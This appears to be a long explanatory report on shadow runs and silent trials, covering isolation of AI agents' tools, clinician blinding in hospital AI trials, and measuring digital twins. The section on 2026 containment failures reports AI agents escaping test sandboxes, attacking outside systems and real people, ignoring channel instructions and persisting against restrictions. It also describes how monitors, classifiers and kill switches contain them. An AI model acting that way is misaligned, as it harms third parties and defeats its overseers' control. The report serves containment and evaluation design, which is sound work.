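Alternating blocks can't reveal effects that outlast a block. If the shadow run uses up a shared daily quota in the morning, the incumbent has none left all afternoon, whether the shadow run is on or off. Longer blocks help, and so does a comparison with records from before the installation, although the season or workload may have changed since then.

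To test a command path directly, the team sends a harmless command with a unique label from the candidate's side, such as one telling a valve to move to the position it is already in. The team searches the real system's logs for the label, which must never appear there. An operator should also send a command with a different label by the authorised route and check that it does appear, because an empty log may only mean that the logging doesn't work. The team repeats the test for every path it knows, and again after each change to the network or permissions.

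Finding paths that nobody thought of requires a different test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that should be out of reach. An organisation planning a shadow run could set similar agents to work on a copy of its set-up. It shouldn't use the live one, because a successful attempt would interfere with the real system.

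### Stand-ins for an agent's tools

Side effects matter most when the candidate is a software agent, a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools such as a search engine, an email account or a command line. An agent handling a complaint may issue a refund and email the customer before it writes its reply, and discarding the reply undoes neither action. Microsoft's guide to shadow testing describes "zero impact" on the live service because users never receive the candidate's replies, which is reasonable for a service that only replies but not for such an agent.

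A sound design routes every tool call through a gateway. The gateway allows calls that the team has checked and listed as harmless reads, redirects every write to a stand-in, and blocks everything else. It also holds the passwords, so the agent never has them. The team has to draw up the list carefully, because reading can change things too. Opening an email may mark it as read, and fetching a web page sends a request to somebody's server. A command line can do almost anything, so the team has to run it inside a sealed copy of the system.

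The simplest stand-in returns an error for every write. But then the team is testing an agent that can't do its job, and a persistent agent may look for another way to do it. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an experimental model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

A stand-in that always returns "done" can also lead the agent to repeat its actions. Suppose an agent that manages spare parts receives a stock figure of 12 and orders 40 more. The stand-in confirms delivery for Thursday, but on Thursday the live data still show 12 because nobody placed the order, so the agent orders again. To prevent this, the stand-in has to record the order and add 40 to the stock figure that the agent receives. This makes it a small twin of the supplier, and it can be wrong, since the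 real supplier might have had only 25 parts left.

The team can measure the stand-in's error rate by sending it copies of the incumbent's real requests and comparing its replies with the real ones. If 480 out of 500 replies agree, 4% are wrong. An agent that makes 20 such calls per task would get at least one wrong reply in about 56% of its tasks, if the errors are independent. The check covers only the kinds of request the incumbent makes, so the stand-in may be less accurate for an agent that works differently.

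Engadget reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages. This is good enough for training, where some outdated pages matter little, but a shadow run needs current information. One solution is a separate machine that fetches a fixed list of pages and passes them to the agent over a one-way link. The agent must not be able to add pages to the list, because requesting a page sends a message to the outside world.

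### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly acted on outside systems in ways their testers had not intended. Several of these tests depended on the same kinds of barrier as shadow runs, though none was a shadow run.

In July, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment run by another company.

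The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

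NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. A monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it was expected to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

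Neither instructions nor the models' own judgement was a reliable barrier. OpenAI told its experimental model to work only through Slack, but the model found a way to post publicly on GitHub. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its own work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

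In a shadow run, the candidate would usually be right to believe that its actions have no real effect. So if the team forgets to replace a real interface with a stand-in, even a well-behaved candidate has no reason to hold back from using it.

The laboratories have since put more weight on barriers that don't depend on models behaving well. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends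 the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in sandboxes with restricted privileges, uses virtual machines to separate them further from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company requires the boundary to hold even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. It also monitors the models, because the Hugging Face incident convinced it that sandboxes alone are not enough.

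After the July incident, OpenAI removed many connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its test agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. A shadow run needs such services too, and they are easy to overlook because they don't carry commands. The safest arrangement is to keep all the candidate's logs and logins on its own side, where staff can read the results without a connection back to the real system.

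These measures are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports great cost and delays to research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. An organisation testing a narrow candidate, such as a program that only proposes valve settings, needs much less. The full set is most justified when the candidate can write and run code.

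OpenAI has also built an emergency stop called Control Room. A model needs Control Room's permission before it generates output, so a stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. If Control Room fails, the models can't run until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI says a stop takes effect within 35 seconds. A controller with a 100 ms deadline goes through 350 cycles in that time, so such a stop could limit the damage from a leak but could not replace the barriers.

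## Keeping people unaffected: what hospitals learned from silent trials

Technical barriers can't stop staff from learning what the candidate would do. Hospitals have had to deal with this problem directly, because their incumbent is a clinician whose judgement the trial must not influence.

### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, the treating clinicians do not see the model's output. Such trials are also called "shadow trials" and "shadow evaluations", according to McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. They often need no digital twin, because the model predicts something the hospital will learn anyway, such as a diagnosis or a date of discharge. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted at admission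 how long each young heart patient would stay. For six months in 2024, the hospital stored the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions out of clinicians' sight, and researchers compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that automates silent trials in pathology, where specialists diagnose disease from tissue slides. At set intervals, the software searches the laboratory's records for new cases and sends each slide to a frozen model. It labels each job with the slide and the model version so overlapping searches don't process the same slide twice. It also logs every step, so the team can count missed eligible cases, failed runs and predictions that came too late to be useful.

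Blinding means keeping people from information that could bias them. The treating clinicians are the first priority, but the people who establish the correct answer also need to be blinded. If a pathologist sees the model's prediction before settling on a diagnosis, the prediction can influence the diagnosis that the team then uses to score the model.

### The Toronto leak

The best-known failure of blinding happened at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. The patients were infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Many recover without treatment, but some need surgery. Doctors follow them with ultrasound and may order a nuclear scan, which involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. The hospital's model estimated from the ultrasound images whether a child would need surgery, and its developers hoped it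 would spare some children the scan.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how, from August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and kept them from the clinicians. But Mandy Rickard, one of the paper's authors, both oversaw the model and was the nurse practitioner who led the hydronephrosis clinic, which saw up to 100 children a month.

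Rickard gradually found she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%, according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. She had made no other changes to her practice, and the model was not yet guiding anyone's care. The team called the effect "induced belief revision" and described two ways it can arise. A clinician may learn the model's patterns by repeatedly seeing its inputs and outputs. Collecting and labelling the data can also change a clinician's intuition, even one who never sees a prediction.

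Fewer invasive scans are good for children if nobody misses an obstruction, and SickKids regards the change as beneficial, but it distorts the comparison between the model and the clinic. Suppose the model would send 55 of every 100 children for a scan. It would save 25 scans at a clinic that sends 80, but only three at the same clinic after the leak, when staff send 58. The hospital might then drop a useful tool because its staff had already started sending fewer children for scans.

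The leak can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and they acknowledge that this depends partly on the surgeon's judgement. If the model's tendencies influence who gets a scan, and the scan influences who gets surgery, the model's measured accuracy rises even though the model hasn't improved.

A team also can't assume that clinicians will learn something useful from the model. The first version of the Toronto model did no better than chance on live patients, so learning to think like it would not have helped a clinician.

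### What else could explain the fall

The 80% and 58% come from one clinician's referrals before and after, so the change could have other explanations. She may have become better at her job. At 100 children a month, she would have had up to 3,600 appointments in three years and learned how many of those children turned out well. Guidelines and families' preferences can also change in that time.

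The children in the later trial, which used the refined model, may also have been less ill. About 30% of the kidneys in the first silent trial were in the mildest group, with a urine-collecting area less than 6 mm wide, compared with 40% in the later one. The share of patients who had surgery fell from 30% to 14%.

But a shift in kidney width of this size would not be enough. Suppose the clinic had skipped the scan only for the mildest cases. To scan 80 children in 100, it would have skipped 20 of the mildest 30, or two-thirds. With 40 mild cases, skipping two-thirds would mean skipping about 27 children and scanning 73. Even this extreme assumption explains only about 7 of the 22 points. A milder mix is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the calculation doesn't rule it out, because the two trial groups may not match the whole three years and kidney width is only one sign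 of severity. Referral rates over the same years from a similar clinic that had no contact with the model would be a better check.

### Testing whether the blinding held

Drug researchers sometimes test blinding by asking participants to guess which treatment they received. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* used the same test with cardiologists, who reviewed initial measurements made by either an AI or a sonographer and then guessed which. They were right for 32.3% of the scans, wrong for 24.2%, and unsure about the rest. Bang's blinding index is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so 0 indicates perfect blinding. It was 0.075 for one group and 0.088 for the other, both well within the usual limit of 0.2.

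Clinicians in a silent trial should see no model output, so the team needs to ask them a different question. It can show them old cases and ask what the model would predict. A good clinician will often agree with a good model, so only a rise over time is suspicious. If a nurse predicts the model's output correctly in 70 of 100 cases before the run and in 85 of 100 different cases a year later, chance would produce a change that large only about once in 100 tries. If colleagues who never worked with the model stay at 70, a leak is the most likely cause. Nobody should tell the clinicians which guesses were right, because that would teach them to predict the model's output.

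SickKids proposes limiting clinicians' exposure to the model, especially where one person provides most of the care. But Kwong and colleagues recommend using the silent trial to find out how long clinicians take to operate the tool and whether they understand its predictions, which requires showing them the predictions. Hospitals can do both by testing the tool on old cases with clinicians who are not treating the trial's patients.

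### What 75 trials measured

Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025. They found 891 articles and kept 75, from 16 countries. Nearly all reported technical scores, such as how reliably the model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians on site had established, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The trial teams paid less attention to the people involved, including how staff interact with the system and whether anyone consulted patients.

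Readers can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether the clinicians stayed unaffected. A report also needs to state who could see the predictions, who labelled the data, whether any of these people treated patients, and whether the clinic's own decisions changed during the trial. In Toronto, the warning sign would have been the drop in referrals, which the model's accuracy would not have shown.

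No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, leads Project CANAIRI, an international consortium that is developing them. She and her colleagues want silent trials to cover more than accuracy, including data security, fairness to local patients and the choice of thresholds for risk categories. Choosing a threshold is a form of tuning, so a team that does this during a silent trial then needs fresh data for the test itself.

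McCradden would eventually like silent trials to become mandatory. Agreement on what they must report should come first, or a mandate will mostly produce more uneven evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence from the silent phase as "conceptually unsettled".

### When the silent system sees an emergency

Suppose a silent model flags a blood clot in a patient's lung that the radiologist's report doesn't mention. Anyone on the trial team who sees the flag has to choose between warning the clinicians and protecting the comparison between the model and normal care. The team should decide which to do before the run starts.

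One option is strict silence, in which clinicians don't see the model's output. A British evaluation of chest X-ray software, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the output from clinicians, anonymised the data and reviewed the results afterwards. The argument for this is that the model is unproven, false alarms do harm, and patients get the care they would have had without it. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, ran software over past chest images at a British hospital trust to find what the original reports had missed. Of the 52 possible lung clots it flagged, only six were real. But strict silence is defensible only if nobody reads the output while it could still help, because a doctor on the team who knows of a probable clot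 should not withhold it just to follow the protocol.

A second option is an independent monitor who may break the silence. Drug trial protocols already set out when staff may learn which treatment a participant received. In *Multimodal analysis of the effects of dexamethasone on high-altitude cerebral oedema*, staff could open a code-break envelope after any adverse event, and copies were kept in the scanner suite and the pharmacy. A monitor can use medical judgement to rule out false alarms, but that judgement varies between people. *A Just Standard*, an article on unexpected findings in brain-imaging research, warns that leaving the decision to each researcher will produce different outcomes in borderline cases, and that a data scientist is very unlikely to have the expertise to spot an abnormality in a scan. The monitor therefore has to be a clinician, but one who does not treat the trial's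 patients, and has to be on call whenever the model runs.

The team can instead decide beforehand which findings justify a warning, how confident the model must be and how quickly someone must act. This rule treats patients alike, and the hospital can explain it to them in advance. But it relies on the model's confidence, which the trial has not yet tested, and on a list that can't include every emergency.

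For dangers that are severe, urgent and treatable, the best approach is to have a clinician review the cases that cross the threshold and decide whether to warn the ward. Bhatia and colleagues had a slower version. One scientist held the key linking the anonymous images to patients' names. If two senior radiologists confirmed a significant finding, the scientist could identify the patient, and the hospital would notify the clinical team by its normal procedure. The software flagged 330 findings in about 13,000 examinations, and the radiologists confirmed 63. At those rates, a hospital with 200 examinations a day would have a manageable load of about five flags to review and one to confirm. But in a live trial, the review would have to be finished within minutes or hours.

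Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* pointed out that AI can find risks unrelated to the reason for a heart tracing, which raises the question of whether a patient has a right not to know about them. A raised risk of disease in ten years is not an emergency and can wait until the trial ends, so it doesn't belong on the list of findings that justify breaking silence.

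### Recording a broken silence

Each time someone tells staff about a warning from the silent model, the log should record the model's version and output, what the staff had found and decided before the warning, which rule applied, who told whom, and what happened to the patient. The staff's earlier findings and decisions matter most, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

The case also has to stay in the results. Suppose 20 patients in a trial have a dangerous condition. Staff find 14 unaided. The model flags five of the other six, and the monitor warns the staff about all five. No one finds the last patient until later.

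| How the team counts the five warnings | Staff's detection rate |
|---|---|
| As found by staff | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Left out | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| As missed by staff | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Counting the five cases as found credits the staff with the model's work, and leaving them out excludes the model's best results. Counting them as missed may be unfair to the staff, who might have found some of them an hour later. The team should therefore report a range, from 70% to 95%. It should also note which staff received a warning and analyse their later cases separately, because staff learn something about what the model looks for from every warning.

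### People who know they are being compared

Staff may also behave differently when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, hospital staff followed hand-washing rules 24 percentage points more often when the observers were visible than when they were hidden. An effect of that size could reverse a result. If human controllers normally follow a procedure 60% of the time but 84% during a shadow run, a candidate that follows it 75% of the time will look worse than the incumbent, although it would improve on normal practice.

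Other evidence is less clear. *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* reports that critical-care staff spent about the same share of time on social activities in the first minutes of an observation as over the whole observation. This is evidence against a reaction to the observer only if such a reaction would fade during the observation. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies, most of which found some effect, but they differed too much to show how large it is or when it occurs. These studies concern being watched by people. Staff who think the machine may replace them have more at stake and could react more strongly or in a different direction.

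Switching the shadow run on and off won't reveal this effect if staff know about the run throughout, because they may behave better than usual during both the on and off periods. Records from before the announcement give a better baseline. Promising staff that managers won't see individual scores also removes one reason to perform for the test, if the organisation keeps that promise.

### Consent and privacy

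A silent trial uses patients' records even though it doesn't change their treatment. The chest X-ray evaluation had approval as a service evaluation and used anonymised data. Bhatia and colleagues had their trial reviewed by a research ethics committee and put an opt-out slip in patients' appointment letters, with information in the area's five most common minority languages. The trial had 6,207 participants, and 394 people opted out.

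Full anonymisation makes it impossible to warn a patient, which is why Bhatia and colleagues kept a key. Requiring consent can skew the sample. Their study excluded adults who could not understand the information or consent for themselves, and a live trial with the same rule would leave out unconscious emergency patients, for whom a missed finding may matter most. The team would then have to remove such patients from the operating domain or find another legal basis for including them.

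Of 44 families who answered the Toronto questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about AI.

### Control rooms and other workplaces

The Toronto leak would be easy to repeat in a control room. An experienced controller who reviews the candidate's decisions in the morning and works the same sector in the afternoon is in Rickard's position. The simplest rule is that anyone who sees the candidate's output or the twin's forecasts, or labels data for either, works elsewhere until the run ends. This includes supervisors, who may unintentionally pass on what they have seen. A read-only dashboard doesn't prevent the leak, because staff can still learn from what they see on it.

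The team should also plot measures of the incumbent's behavior each month, such as level changes per 100 aircraft, next to the same measures from a similar sector without a shadow run. A gradual shift in only the shadowed sector would be a reason to look for a leak.

Control-room emergencies leave less time to act than those on most hospital wards. If two aircraft are two minutes from a collision, a panel of experts is too slow to help, so the person authorised to break silence needs a live view and a direct line to the supervisor. Many control rooms already have independent alarms for the most urgent dangers, and these must stay on during the run. The monitor then has to step in only when the candidate detects a danger that both the staff and the alarms have missed.

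A small plant may have only two operators who understand the process well enough to judge the candidate's decisions, too few to separate the roles. It can borrow reviewers from another plant or store the candidate's output unread until the run is over. Storing the output protects the comparison completely, but nobody will be reading it during the run to catch an emergency the operators have missed.

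## Measuring the twin against the real system

If the barriers and the blinding hold, the real record shows what the system does under the incumbent alone, and the team can score the twin against it. Software does this in a loop:

1. Put all the data on one clock.
2. Load the latest measured state of the real system into the twin.
3. Run the twin forward over the look-ahead time, feeding it the commands the incumbent actually gives.
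4. Compare the prediction with the measurement for the same moment.
5. Reset the twin to the latest measured state and start again.

Clock errors are easy to mistake for model errors. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles in 6 seconds, so if the twin's clock is 6 seconds behind the radar's, every predicted position is 0.8 nautical miles out even if the model is perfect. In *OpenTwin*, a paper on a twin of a mobile-phone network, Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) convert all measurements to a common clock and a fixed sampling interval, and flag readings that may be unreliable.

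The twin receives the incumbent's commands because the test measures how well it predicts their effects. Otherwise it would also have to predict the controller's next instruction, and an unexpected turn would count as an error in the aircraft model. For wind, however, a live twin has only a forecast. Tests on old data often use a reanalysis, which meteorologists compute afterwards from observations, and this gives the twin information it would not have live. Keane and colleagues say that the effect of switching between forecast and reanalysis still needs assessing.

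*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends deciding before the test which runs count as failed, such as those where a server was unreachable, and applying the same rule to the real network and the twin. The team should also count the forecasts the twin never delivered. If the software crashes in the busiest hours and the team leaves those hours out, the crashes will lower the mean error.

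### How frequent resets hide a bad model

Unless the twin is periodically reset to match the real system, small errors build up until the comparison is meaningless. But each reset also erases the accumulated error, so a twin with a bad model can look accurate if it is reset often enough.

Suppose a twin gets an aircraft's speed wrong by 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). After one radar update, or 6 seconds, its predicted position is off by 15 × 6/3,600 = 0.025 nautical miles, about 46 metres. After 10 minutes it is off by 2.5 nautical miles, half the usual separation between aircraft.

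| Look-ahead time | Position error | Share of the 5-mile separation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.025 miles | 0.5% |
| 1 minute | 0.25 miles | 5% |
| 6 minutes | 1.5 miles | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 miles | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 3.75 miles | 75% |

An error of this size is realistic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that its twin of London's airspace had a mean airspeed error of about 17 knots for one common airliner in descent. If the plan allows 1.5 miles of error per aircraft, the twin in the example is good enough for forecasts up to 6 minutes ahead. The agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) simulates its options 15 minutes ahead, about as far as sector controllers usually look. A test with 6-second resets would give almost no evidence of whether this agent could rely on the twin.

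Keane and colleagues use two look-ahead times. One is a single radar update, short enough to contain at most one instruction. The other runs from one instruction to the next, so its length varies. It may also be short in a busy sector, so the team should add fixed look-ahead times up to the candidate's planning horizon. These longer forecasts overlap, so successive ones, like successive readings, add very little new evidence.

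Plotting the twin's forecast error against look-ahead time helps identify the cause. A wrong starting position produces a roughly constant error, a wrong speed makes the error grow in proportion to time, and a wrong acceleration makes it grow with the square of time.

Continuous correction can hide a bad model in the same way as frequent resets. Zhang and colleagues infer the settings of a phone network, such as its bandwidth, from its measurements and run a simulator with them. The simulator's median error was between 14% and 35%, depending on the size of the network. A filter that keeps adjusting the simulator's output towards recent measurements reduced this to between 3% and 7%. But when a search found settings that reproduced the measurements better, only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the others moved away. A twin that matches current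 measurements with the wrong settings may fail when somebody changes a setting. The team should therefore also measure the error with the correction held fixed from the start of each forecast.

### What each measure misses

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. Keane and colleagues calculate it separately along the aircraft's path, across it and vertically, because the causes differ. A wrong speed produces an error along the path, while a wrong route produces an error across it.

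A mean can hide a dangerous failure. If 99 aircraft are 0.1 miles out and one is 6 miles out, the mean is only 0.16 miles. The maximum reveals the failure, but it tends to rise with the length of the run, and a single data fault can determine it. For example, if two aircraft share a callsign in the records, they look like one aircraft jumping back and forth between two places. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends also reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles, the values that 95% and 99% of cases stay below. These are more stable than the maximum, but for the 100 aircraft above, the 95th percentile is 0.1 miles, which also hides the failure.

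A twin usually predicts several quantities, and a weighted error combines them in one score:

S = Σ wₘ|dₘ| / Σ wₘ

Here, dₘ is the percentage error in quantity m and wₘ is its weight. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing each quantity's priority by its typical size or variation, so that quantities that fluctuate a lot don't dominate the score. Bista squares the weighted errors, which makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Without squaring, and with equal weights, a twin with errors of 2%, 2%, 2% and 30% gets the same score, 9%, as one with four errors of 9%. Percentage errors also become huge when the true value is close to zero, as happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests when part of the real network fell idle.

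If the twin contains a copy of the incumbent's controller, its output can match the real system even though its physics is wrong. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees whether the walls are well insulated or not, so a twin with the wrong insulation still predicts the right temperature, and the error shows up only in the amount of heating used. Viola and Chen (2020), in *Digital Twin Enabled Smart Control Engineering as an Industrial AI*, built a twin of a small temperature-controlled heating and cooling device. They say that matching such a twin to reality means matching the input signals as well as the output, then checking it against other data.

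### Comparing distributions

A probabilistic twin produces a range of possible outcomes, so the team can compare the distribution of predicted outcomes with that of real ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of outcomes at or below each value. It ranges from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum average amount by which the predicted values would have to move to match the real distribution, and it has the same unit as the values.

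Suppose the twin predicts that four descents will take 10, 11, 12 and 13 minutes. If they actually take 10, 11, 12 and 14 minutes, the KS distance is 0.25, because a quarter of the real descents last longer than any predicted one. The Wasserstein distance is 0.25 minutes. If the last descent takes 23 minutes instead of 14, the KS distance is still 0.25, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 2.5 minutes. A team that reports only the KS distance would miss how late the last aircraft was.

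Neither distance shows whether the twin was right about any particular aircraft. If it predicts 10 minutes for one aircraft and 20 for another, and the reverse happens, both distances are zero although each prediction is off by 10 minutes. Comparing only total descent times can also hide differences that affect safety. Two aircraft can reach the same level at the same moment by very different paths, and a third aircraft in between may be safe from only one of them. *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach* (2025) compares rates of descent as well, because the rate is harder to reproduce.

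Keane and colleagues set no fixed limit for either distance because a reasonable limit depends on the shape of the data and the number of samples. With 100 real and 100 predicted values, chance will produce a KS distance above 0.19 about one time in 20, even if the twin is perfect. With 10,000 of each, that threshold is 0.019.

### Coverage

A probabilistic twin's forecasts can also include a measure of uncertainty, such as an interval that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If 164 of 200 outcomes do, coverage is 82%. If the intervals were correct, coverage over 200 independent forecasts would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A shortfall of 8 points is therefore very unlikely to be chance, so the twin is overconfident. Coverage of 87% (174 of 200) would be well within normal variation.

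Prediction intervals can achieve good coverage by being too wide to be useful, so the team should also report their width. Coverage can also be good overall but poor in one condition. Suppose 172 of 180 outcomes in calm weather fall inside the interval, but only 8 of 20 in storms. Overall coverage is then 90%, even though coverage in storms is only 40%.

Some twins adjust their intervals as they run. In Zhang and colleagues' method, with a target of 90%, each miss widens the interval by 0.9 of an adjustment step and each hit narrows it by 0.1, so the changes cancel out when one outcome in ten falls outside. When the errors became larger than any in the calibration data, these intervals still contained 87.8% of outcomes, compared with 74.6% for intervals of fixed width. But in simulated runs of 27 to 35 steps with changed traffic, coverage reached only about 85%, because the intervals could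 not widen fast enough. A twin can therefore have correct long-run coverage and still miss repeatedly right after a change, when the candidate may most need a reliable forecast.

### Finding where an error comes from

A bad forecast can come from the data, from how the twin represents the data, or from the twin's model. Keane and colleagues separate these causes by comparing one layer at a time, using the twin's replay mode, which reproduces recorded movements without predicting anything.

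| Comparison | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Live data against the archive for the same hours | Late, missing or differently coded readings |
| Live data against the twin's replay of them | Rounding, missing aircraft, instructions the twin can't represent |
| Replay against prediction | Errors in the model of how the system behaves |

The order of the comparisons matters because each one uses the previous layer as its reference. If the live data are wrong, an accurate replay only reproduces the errors.

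The replay comparison has exposed several limitations in the airspace twin. It can't represent holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and it treats an instruction to fly at a certain speed or faster as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. The replay can also help isolate wind errors. The twin uses the wind to convert an aircraft's ground speed into airspeed, which the team compares with the airspeed the aircraft reports.

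Other faults enter earlier, in the recorded instructions. Controllers sometimes tell a pilot to descend when ready, but the system may record this as an order to descend now. The simulated aircraft then descends at once while the real one stays level, which looks like an error in the aircraft model even when the model is sound. Keane and colleagues correct the label by checking on radar when the descent began. This works for archived data, but a live twin doesn't have that information in advance, so the error will remain in the shadow run.

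To measure how much the data contribute to the twin's prediction error, the team can predict the same hour twice, once from the live feed and once from the archive. If the forecast from the archive is much better, the feed is the first thing to check.

### Two hospital models that failed on live data

Hospitals have documented the difference between archived and live data most clearly. Their models predict diagnoses rather than simulate a system, but depend on incoming data as much as a twin does. They are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen well one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

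The kidney-ultrasound model in Toronto had an AUC of 0.90 on archived images and 0.50 in its first silent trial in 2020. Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the AUC fell because the trial patients were younger and more often had an obstructed right kidney than those in the archive. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the obstruction barely helped. The main cause was the file format, as the archived images were compressed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and tested it on a second group of new patients, where its AUC was 0.91. The result from the second group is better evidence because the team had found the fix by experimenting on the first.

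The failed version marked every kidney as obstructed. Its sensitivity, the share of obstructed kidneys it caught, therefore rose from 92% to 100%, but its specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys it correctly cleared, fell from 69% to zero. Reporting only the sensitivity would have made a useless model look improved.

The other model, from a children's hospital at Stanford, predicted which patients would develop chronic kidney disease within a year of leaving. Morse, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model*, ran it silently on 1,270 admissions in 2019, and its AUC fell to 0.63, from 0.76 on archived data. The share of children with a sudden kidney injury had halved between the archived data and the trial, from 38% to 19%, possibly in part because the hospital had joined a programme to prevent such injuries.

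The size of the drop is uncertain because only 380 of the 1,270 children had enough follow-up tests to show whether they were ill, and only 20 of those had the disease. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.76 for the AUC of 0.63. Morse and colleagues found the drop statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the data don't show whether the model had become slightly worse or useless.

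Newer silent trials have found smaller drops in performance. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a silent trial covering 5,882 appointments over 13 months. Prostate scans had become more common, and staff left the reason for the appointment, the model's most useful input, blank less often. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent run on 884 clinical notes between May and July 2025. The system did worse than on archived notes, and the researchers attributed this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

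In a study of intensive-care beds at a British hospital trust, a team that chose a model from archived data alone would have made the wrong choice. According to *Development of a machine learning model*, the hospital's existing planning system appeared to predict demand better than the new models on archived data, but a simple new model did better on live data. A model with more inputs lost more accuracy on live data than the simple one, because the archive contained completed records, while staff had not yet filled in some of those fields when the model made its live predictions.

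### Baselines and breakdowns

An error of 1 mile may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the forecast was, so the team should compare the twin with the plan's crude baseline at every look-ahead time. Over 6 seconds, a forecast that assumes an aircraft keeps its speed and direction is very hard to improve on. Keane and colleagues also require their twin to predict significantly better than BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance.

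The real system's own variation limits how small the twin's measured error can get. Zhang and colleagues ran the same simulated network twice with different random events and measured the gap between the runs. At five of seven network sizes, the corrected twin's error was no larger than this gap, so there was little left to improve.

A forecaster that beats a baseline is not necessarily a digital twin. Chronos-Bolt, a general-purpose forecasting model, matched the error of Zhang and colleagues' corrected twin without any training on their data. Such a model extrapolates from past values but does not simulate a network whose settings can be changed, so it is little help in predicting the effects of actions that were not taken.

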